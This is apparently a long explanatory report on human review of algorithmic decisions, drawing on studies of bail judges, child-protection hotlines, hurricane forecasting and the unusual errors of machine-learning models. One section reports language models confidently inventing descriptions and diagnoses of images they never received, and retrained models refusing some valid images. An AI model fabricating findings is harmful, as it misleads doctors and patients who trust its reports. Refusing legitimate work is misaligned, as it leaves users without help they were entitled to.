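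### Why it can be rational to defer

Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and a doctor 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent, so the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether the tool is right or wrong. On yes-or-no questions, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. In 1,000 cases, only the tool is right in 142.5 (0.95 × 0.15) and only the doctor is right in 42.5 (0.05 × 0.85), so the tool is right in 77% of these 185 disagreements.

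A doctor who knows these figures and has only a differing opinion should therefore defer to the tool. When the two disagree, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the tool is right, and those odds already take the doctor's opinion into account. To justify an override, the doctor needs further evidence about this patient that is more than 3.4 times as likely to appear when the tool is wrong as when it is right (a likelihood ratio above 3.4). Suppose the doctor notices an oddity that appears in 20% of the disagreements where the tool is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the tool is still right in about 63% of such cases.

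Much weaker evidence can justify overruling a tool when its accuracy is close to the reviewer's. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, says that in the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. If their errors were independent, the formula would be right in only 56% of yes-or-no disagreements, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would be enough to justify overruling it.

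Accuracy also varies by type of case. A doctor who is right 85% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time about one condition. If the doctor's errors are independent of the tool's, the doctor should overrule the tool on types of case where the doctor is more reliable. Deferral rules use the same variation to pass selected cases to a person. A reviewer working alone has difficulty identifying these cases, since people can also feel sure of themselves where the tool is more reliable.

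### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of evidence good enough to override a formula. The formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula.

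Suppose that one person in a hundred goes to the cinema on the day they break a leg. Learning of the broken leg then moves the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of a visit to 99 to 1 against, a likelihood ratio of about 900. The evidence is this strong because a broken leg is easy to establish and its effect on an evening out is obvious. The formula reasonably leaves it out, because hardly any of the professors in its data will have just broken a leg.

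A fact that the tool has already used is not by itself a reason to override it, however alarming the fact looks. An officer who raises a VioGén rating because the man used a weapon may be counting the weapon twice, unless something about this weapon or this attack matters that a yes-or-no answer can't record. What the neighbours heard is more likely to justify a change, because the program had no information from them.

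In a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians left to decide for themselves when to override a tool find too many exceptions. Almost every case has some unusual feature, so a reviewer who looks for a reason to disagree will usually find one.

### When tool and reviewer make the same mistakes

The 77% figure assumes that the tool and the doctor make errors independently. It would change if both were wrong about the same patient more or less often, even if the tool remained 95% accurate and the doctor 85%.

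| Cases in 1,000 where both are wrong | Tool's errors that the doctor alone would get right | Tool is right when they disagree | Both are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 7.5 (independent errors) | 85% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 40% | 86% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 5.6% |

The more the doctor's and the tool's errors overlap, the weaker the case for overriding the tool when they disagree, and the less reassuring it is when they agree. In the last row, the doctor is also wrong in all 50 cases the tool gets wrong, so a second opinion from this doctor is useless. In the first row, the two never make the same mistake, yet the tool is still right in three out of four disagreements because it makes a third as many errors. But whenever they agree in that row, the answer is correct, so the hospital could focus on the 200 cases where they differ and order another test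 for those.

A human reviewer and a tool make some of the same errors when they work from the same record. The officer who assessed Lobna Hemid and the program that rated her both relied on an interview with an exhausted woman, so any gap in her answers affected both assessments. Rereading those answers adds little, so an officer helps more by speaking to the neighbours, whose account can be wrong in different ways.

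Weather forecasters use two kinds of model. Conventional models solve the equations of the atmosphere, while newer AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the two make different types of errors, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a forecast is.

### What experiments have found

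*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Complementarity, where the combination beats both, was therefore not the usual outcome.

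When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). Combining them also reduced performance on tasks that involved choosing between set options. On tasks that involved creating something, there was a small gain that could be due to chance. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

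One set of experiments in the collection shows the contrast well because it kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

When people identified birds, accuracy rose by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern is simple arithmetic, because a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI is right in most disagreements, so even a stubborn reviewer does little damage.

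These experiments covered mostly older, non-generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 results draw on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. In these, people with AI still did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, even though the AI was more capable.

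Two findings in the update suggest ways to improve how people and AI work together. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the earlier analysis. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues regard them as ideas to test.

The average loss should not be applied directly to a court or a welfare office. The effects varied widely between experiments, and someone judging a hotel review sees the same text as the AI, with no extra information that would justify overriding it. Professionals often know something the tool does not, so the better test is what happens when they override a tool at work.

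### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gives points for factors such as past arrests and the defendant's age, and recommends release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ended. They also had a report with details that the tool ignored, including the circumstances of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any warnings from a pretrial officer.

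The judges are hard to compare with the tool because a judge may override it out of a general preference for releasing fewer people, which isn't evidence of skill or lack of it. The comparison is also hard because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

To deal with the first problem, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure of the judge's discretion is

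ΔM = (misconduct rate under the judge) − (misconduct rate under the tool at the same release rate)

A positive value means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. For the second problem, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their defendants' conduct showed how everyone below that score would behave if released. Where no judge was that lenient, they extrapolated from the trend across judges.

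Letting judges override the tool raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. About 90% did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

These shares depend on the extrapolation. Without random assignment of cases, the same records would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. But the results held up under several methods of extrapolation and definitions of misconduct. They were also similar when the analysis counted only new violent offences, so the judges were probably not sacrificing accuracy on minor matters to prevent serious ones.

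The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

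In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) collect other evidence that irrelevant events influence judges. One study they cite found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A reviewer who overrides the tool because of a bad mood is as likely to reject a correct recommendation as a wrong one, so *h* equals *f* and accuracy falls whenever the tool is right more than half the time.

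Letting only the best tenth of judges override the tool would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify that tenth reliably, even with hundreds of cases for the average judge. The good judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that is a poor basis for deciding who may use discretion.

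### Child-protection workers

A fault in Allegheny County's tool provided an unplanned test of whether call workers notice wrong scores. After the tool went into use in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the workers saw incorrect scores. The highest scores for the risk of placement outside the home came with a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a flagged call.

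*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags, but 43% of those caused by a calculation error. The workers could not have known about the error, but they still had the caller's account and the original records, and most had learned to screen calls without a score.

This shows that the workers were not following the tool blindly, but not that their overrides improved decisions. If the correctly calculated flag counts as the right answer, *h* is 0.43 and *f* is somewhat below 0.34, a ratio of about 1.3. By the formula, such overrides would bring decisions closer to the correct flags only if roughly four in ten flags were wrong. This test is too strict, since even a correct score is only a prediction and the county never expected its workers to follow every flag. Still, it shows that workers can be more likely to override a tool when it is wrong and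 yet be mistaken in most of their overrides.

Calls that the tool scored too low provide better evidence that the workers' judgment helped. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. After a social worker visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underscored calls and 15% of the others. The workers had evidently found families who needed help but whom the tool had scored too low.

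*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of suspected maltreatment in one US county. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which families to visit, and for a random selection of families they could look up a risk score from 1 to 20. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before.

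The teams investigated more of the children who were really at risk of harm, but not more of the children with high scores, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score summed up a family's history and left the workers more time to consider recent changes. The score also measures how much danger a child is in, not how much an investigation would help. A family already receiving support might have a high score and gain little from another investigation.

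The trial compared workers with and without the tool, but had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the tool would have performed alone and concluded that workers with the tool would probably have done better, both for children's safety and for fairness. This is some of the best evidence for complementarity in public administration, but the comparison with the tool alone is an estimate, not an experimental result like the 21%.

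Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Here too the score improved the work of people who kept their discretion, but the trial doesn't show whether they made better decisions than the score alone would have.

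Child-protection workers may have done better than bail judges because they had a new allegation that the score did not include and, in Grimon and Mills's county, discussed it as a group. The bail judges usually decided based on a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

### Hurricane forecasters

Hurricane forecasting is a useful comparison because forecasters soon find out whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours and later measures how far the storm was from the predicted position. Forecasters began using AI models in 2025, including one from Google DeepMind.

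The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model was beating the official track forecasts for the second year running. Through 6 September 2026, its track errors were as much as 30% smaller for five-day forecasts. It only matched the official forecast in predicting storm strength.

The centre's own figures for 2025 showed a smaller lead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found the model slightly better than the official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours, and better in the eastern Pacific at 48 to 120 hours. Forecasters receive the output of the models in this comparison in time to use it, so in principle they could have done better by copying DeepMind's track. The 2025 track figures do not support Hogsett's statement that the official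 forecast surpasses any individual model.

Forecasters can identify the best model more easily after a season than during it. In 2025 they had dozens of models to choose from and no record of how DeepMind's had performed. They had more reason to follow it in 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed that October, conventional models pointed towards Louisiana while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. Models that work in similar ways may go wrong together, so agreement among several conventional models may be weaker evidence against a single AI model than it appears.

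Some of the lost accuracy is deliberate, because the centre adjusts its forecasts gradually even though this makes its errors somewhat larger. Models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and an official forecast that did the same would make it very hard for a county to decide whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had the smallest errors overall but jumped about, while the official track moved steadily east. Average error does not measure the benefit of this steadiness.

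Human forecasters also kept an advantage in detecting rapid intensification, a rare and dangerous event in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecasts detected more episodes between 2023 and 2025 than the models did. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model was available, so the advantage may not last.

Forecasters can also move a predicted position part of the way toward another forecast, which they couldn't do with a yes-or-no answer. If two forecasts are equally good and their errors are independent, their average has half the error variance of either. For storm strength, the most accurate guidance in 2026 was a weighted combination of models that corrects for their known biases, which was more accurate than both DeepMind's model and the official forecast. Bail judges have some intermediate options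 too, such as releasing a defendant who must report regularly to an officer, but Angelova and colleagues counted every decision as either release or detention.

### What an override rate can show

The override rates of three public bodies vary widely, and none of them shows how good the overrides were.

| Public body | Recommendation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish police | VioGén rating | About 5% |
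| Mid-Atlantic bail court | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic bail court | Detain | 54% |
| Allegheny County hotline | Mandatory investigation | 34% |

An override rate counts overrides of correct and incorrect recommendations together. It equals af + (1 − a)h, where a is the tool's accuracy, f is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer overrides, and h is the share of incorrect recommendations the reviewer overrides. A reviewer who picks out the errors can therefore have the same rate as one who overrides at random.

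Three kinds of reviewer would be expected to have a very low override rate. A perfect reviewer of a tool that is right 99% of the time overrides 1% of its recommendations. A doctor who is less accurate than the tool and finds no decisive fact that it missed should override nothing, even after reading every file carefully. A doctor who signs without reading also overrides nothing. To tell the last two apart, the hospital would have to know what each does with a file that contains strong evidence against the tool's recommendation.

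High override rates don't prove diligence either. The bail judges rejected more than half of all recommendations to detain, and most of the judges would have done better by following the tool. Rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then returned to their earlier behavior, while defendant misconduct hardly changed.

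A recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. A judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may find the decision easier to defend if it turns out badly. How often reviewers override a tool may therefore depend partly on how much blame they expect.

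A low override rate can show that reviewers are missing errors once someone has measured the tool's error rate separately. Reviewers must override the tool to correct an error, so the share of errors they catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If one in ten of Nevada's drafted rulings were wrong and referees changed the outcome of 2% of them, they would be catching at most a fifth of the errors. Calculating the same limit from Spain's 5% override rate would require knowing what share of VioGén's ratings are wrong.

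## Why machine errors differ from human errors

A reviewer who cannot check every recommendation thoroughly has to guess which ones need a closer look, and most people base that guess on their experience of other people's mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes several patterns in those mistakes. People tend to err at the edge of what they know, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They err more when tired or distracted, and they often admit that they don't know. Institutions have built checks around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and marking the correct limb before surgery.

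Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors do not cluster around difficult topics, and that a model gives an absurd answer as confidently as a correct one, so neither the topic nor the model's confidence warns the user of an error. They consider the errors' "weirdness" more distinctive than their frequency or severity. For example, someone who asks a model for business advice needs to know that it can analyze profit and also that it won't make basic mistakes about what money is.

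An error is unfamiliar when a competent person in the field would not expect its location or cause. Such an error is not necessarily a malfunction, because the pattern that causes it often also makes the model more accurate on its test data.

### Clues that predict for the wrong reason

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.) The project用 still chose logistic regression, because another model, built from readable rules, had learned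 that patients with asthma were less likely to die, and the researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this too (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

In the training data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A model that has learned this pattern reports a lower risk for a new patient with asthma and so favours sending the patient home, without the care that kept the earlier patients alive. The doctor receives a single probability that combines dozens of facts. A doctor would know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but could not tell from the number that asthma had lowered it.

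The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected them because they could not find out what similar errors the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of the patients to train a model whose components a doctor can inspect and edit one by one. This model also treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the same about chest pain, but nobody knew at the time because the readable rules did not cover it.

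Images contain clues that people don't usually think of as data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the scans by hospital alone therefore predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two systems, partly because of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

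A pneumonia network trained on scans from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on new scans from the two combined. It scored only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two systems separately, where knowing the hospital didn't help, and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. To test whether the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two systems and 0.641 in Indiana. Using the hospital as a clue had improved the network's test results on the two systems but made it worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

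Suppose an NIH patient has pneumonia. The network has learned that X-rays with NIH's token in the corner, like this patient's, rarely show pneumonia, so the probability it gives is too low. The radiologist compares this probability with the lungs in the X-ray, although the token may have affected the probability more than the lungs did.

A test at another hospital would expose this shortcut, but not some others. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find the tube. It could then do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated emergency patient, who has no tube yet.

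Newer medical models still contain this kind of information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on UNI, a model for analysing tissue samples. Researchers could predict which hospital a sample came from using UNI's internal features, with an AUC of 0.948. Filtering the features reduced this AUC to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. According to the review, a model does not necessarily use everything that researchers can read from its features, so the hospital result does not prove that UNI's diagnoses depended on the hospital.

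### Changed conditions

A tool can also start making errors when it is used in a new place or when something around it changes. The network that Zech and colleagues trained at Mount Sinai ranked patients about as well in Indiana (AUC 0.756) as at Mount Sinai (0.802), and the difference could be due to chance. They then set the threshold at each site so that the network flagged at least 95% of pneumonia cases. Radiologists at both sites would see the same flag, but 48% of flagged patients at Mount Sinai had pneumonia, compared with only 1.1% in Indiana. That was hardly more than the 1.0% rate among all the Indiana patients.

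*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays lost half their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. Models trained on scans from a single region also did badly on scans from other regions.

Changes within one hospital may have a similar effect. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their X-rays without error. If a tool has come to rely on that difference, a new scanner could change its output even when patients' health has not changed. Few radiologists would suspect the scanner as the cause, and Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

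### A target that stands in for what matters

Health systems in the United States use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The tool uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year to predict the cost of their care, which serves as a stand-in for how ill they are. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. The tool learned this pattern and gave Black patients scores that were too low for how ill they were.

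At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors received information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether the programme would help them. They would not have reviewed the case of a seriously ill patient whose low costs led to a score below that line. Comparing the tool's predictions with actual costs would not have exposed the problem either, because the predictions could be right about costs. Allegheny County's score could produce the same kind of error because it predicts placement outside the home, not harm.

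### Facts that never reach the tool

VioGén had no information from Lobna Hemid's neighbours. Similarly, doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and medical history as well as an X-ray, but the networks of Zech and colleagues received only the X-ray. A reviewer who knows what information a tool receives can anticipate gaps like these.

The effect of missing data is harder to anticipate when a model uses it as a predictor. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage, usually means that nobody ran the test or that the doctor assumed a normal result. Caruana and colleagues' model learned to associate these zeros with lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

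Suppose a clinic is too busy to test a patient who looks very ill. The model lowers the patient's risk score because the result is missing. The doctor sees a low score and an empty field, and has little reason to suspect that the empty field helped to produce the score.

### Fluent fabrication

When information is missing, a language model may make it up. Developers train these models to produce likely text, and the likely answer to a question about an X-ray is a description of an X-ray, even if none is attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average across 20 subject areas, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

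Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five types of medical image that did not exist, 200 times for each type. It reported disease much more often than normal findings, and the diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

In a hospital, this could happen when an X-ray fails to upload. The model receives only the question but still returns a detailed finding. The doctor may have the X-ray open on another screen and assume the model had it too. The doctor couldn't tell otherwise from the text, since Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions models gave with and without an image.

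*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that retraining reduced how often ten models answered from blank or wrong images, from between 45% and 88% of the time to between 3% and 18%. The models stopped describing blank images altogether. The remaining errors involved real images of the right type from a different case, probably the mix-up a hospital would find hardest to notice. The retrained models also refused to answer about some valid images.

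Current models also report seeing things that are absent from the images they do receive. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as the spout of a kettle, from the object in each of 452 photographs. They then asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly reported that it was missing in 70% of the photographs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 47%. Three people who answered the same question were right 98% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the people, because Luo and colleagues re-edited any photograph that most of the three got wrong.

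All nine models answered correctly for at least 94% of the original photographs, so they could recognise the parts. Their errors seem to have come from reporting the parts such objects normally have. When Luo and colleagues added a report from a simulated detector that had not found the part, every model improved, but between 44% and 85% of the initial errors remained. A safety inspector using such a model might read that a saw's guard was in place and see no reason to check, because most saws have their guards in place.

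### Measuring how far errors coincide

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, the agreement between two deciders beyond what their accuracies imply. Two deciders agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

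Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the agreement actually observed:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means that the two decision-makers' errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they coincide less often. A κ of 1 means that both err on exactly the same cases.

If a tool is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they agree on 80% of cases instead, κ is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. Both are then wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, compared with 2 if their errors were independent.

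| Cases in 100 where both are wrong | Observed agreement | κ | Tool's 10 errors that the reviewer alone would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | −0.15 | 10 |
| 2 | 74% | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.23 | 5 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.62 | 0 |

At these accuracies, κ cannot exceed 0.62, because the reviewer makes more errors than the tool and so must get some cases wrong that the tool gets right. A reviewer could therefore miss most of the tool's errors even when κ is only moderate.

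Early measurements showed little overlap between human and machine errors. Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The κ was about 0.07 between people and a standard image-recognition network, 0.33 between two people, and 0.71 between that network and another whose design imitates the brain. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test on images unlike those that models usually learn from, the κ between people and more recent vision models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

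*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 960 questions about images to people and to 20 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest κ between a model and the majority of people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others when participants could read the question first and take their time. Each model also correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong. Many of these concerned small details that participants could not enlarge, so people would probably have done better with a zoom button.

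These studies used different images, so the higher recent figures do not prove that models' errors have become more like people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares 45 vision models with a human panel, points out that a model can also become more accurate even if it has difficulty with different cases than people do.

Models have much more in common with one another than people do, and they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know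 Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.

The same pattern appears in Luo and colleagues' photographs, where all nine models missed the same 73 absent parts. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of parts missed by all nine would have been less than one.

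An office that has one model check another's work should expect the second to repeat many of the first one's errors, but this is still a better check than asking the first model again. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models clicked on items in images, and the same model repeated between 64% and 83% of its errors on a second attempt. Disagreement with a different model was a more useful sign of error.

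### Errors that resemble human ones

Some model errors resemble human errors. Schneier and Sanders note that rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes the answers in an opinion poll. Some models also lose track of facts in the middle of a long document. A referee in Nevada who knows how people read long files could reasonably check the facts from the middle first.

Kang and colleagues also found that, among models that process an image and a question together, the more accurate ones tended to miss the same questions as people who had time to study the image. The overlap was larger than accuracy alone would explain. They warn that shared errors do not show that models and people reach their answers in the same way.

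The later evidence also qualifies Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors come at "seemingly random times". Models often repeat their errors on a second attempt, and nine models missed the same 73 parts, so the errors are not random. They look random to people because they don't match what people find difficult. Bengio and colleagues call these capabilities "jagged" because a leading system may answer expert-level science questions and still have trouble counting the objects in a picture.

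Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) described an image-recognition network that classified a pattern of wavy lines as a starfish with more than 99% confidence. When an engineer pointed an unrelated phone app at the same pattern, the app also identified it as a starfish.

Schneier and Sanders propose asking a model the same question in several ways and combining the answers, but recurring errors weaken this safeguard. An error that appears in every answer will survive, though rewording the question may work better than the simple repetition used in the click experiment. Asking models to check their own work also had disappointing results. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, models reviewing their lists of the items on a computer screen confirmed false entries almost as often as true ones.

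### Correctable but hard to anticipate

A reviewer and a model can complement each other only when they make different errors. Luo and colleagues' photographs are an extreme case, because a person looking at the picture would have noticed nearly every missing part that a model overlooked. But the people in that study were answering the question themselves, while a reviewer reading a finished inspection report would first have to suspect that one of its easiest lines was wrong.

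Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 files, and a reviewer has time to study 20 files and picks the ones a human colleague would find hardest. If 8 of the errors are in those files, the reviewer has a chance to catch 8. If the errors are spread evenly over all the files, the reviewer will study only 2 of them on average and miss the other 8, even if each would have been obvious on a proper look. Error consistency does not measure this risk, because it compares two deciders who both examine every case.

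By contrast, when the machine's errors resemble the reviewer's own, the reviewer knows roughly where to look but may make the same mistake when checking.

Reviewers can learn to watch for an unfamiliar error once somebody has found its cause. A doctor who knows about the asthma rule can distrust a low score for a patient with asthma, and a radiologist who knows about the metal token can ask where the training scans came from. But finding the cause can take a long time. The researchers of the 1990s knew about the asthma rule and were looking for similar problems, yet it took about twenty years and a different kind of model to find the one involving chest pain.

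## How unfamiliar errors change people's reliance on a tool

Until someone finds the cause of a tool's errors, reviewers can judge when to trust it only from their experience with it. Some argue that unfamiliar errors make this experience misleading. People predict where a tool will fail from its past failures, as they would with a colleague. Unfamiliar errors don't follow the pattern people expect, so these predictions are wrong. Some people then abandon a tool that is better than they are, while others keep trusting it in the cases where it fails. Neither group relies on the tool appropriately, which means accepting its correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones.

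Experiments have found both reactions, and people generalise from a tool's past answers. There is less evidence that the strangeness of an error causes these reactions, because ordinary errors have produced them too.

### Learning where a tool fails

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes perfect knowledge of a tool's reliability as a function m: x → {T, F}, which marks each input x as one where the user should trust the tool (T) or not (F). Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor working alone would get 85% of the other 50 right. With a perfect m, the doctor would accept the tool's recommendation in the 950 cases, decide the other 50 without it, and get about 992 right in total. Real users have to build m from a limited number of cases, with limited memory.

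Their success depends partly on the tool's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In controlled experiments published in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people learned this boundary better when it was simple and when the tool's errors followed it without exception. A tool that underestimates the risk for every patient with asthma has a simple boundary. If it does so only for asthma patients who are over 70 and have no urea result, a doctor has to notice three facts together. If it is wrong about a random half of asthma patients, the doctor can learn to be wary of it but can never be sure which estimates are wrong.

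An error can be unfamiliar and still easy to learn. Doctors would not expect asthma to lower a pneumonia risk score, but a doctor who could see which scores had turned out too low might work out the rule after a few patients.

### Losing trust after an error

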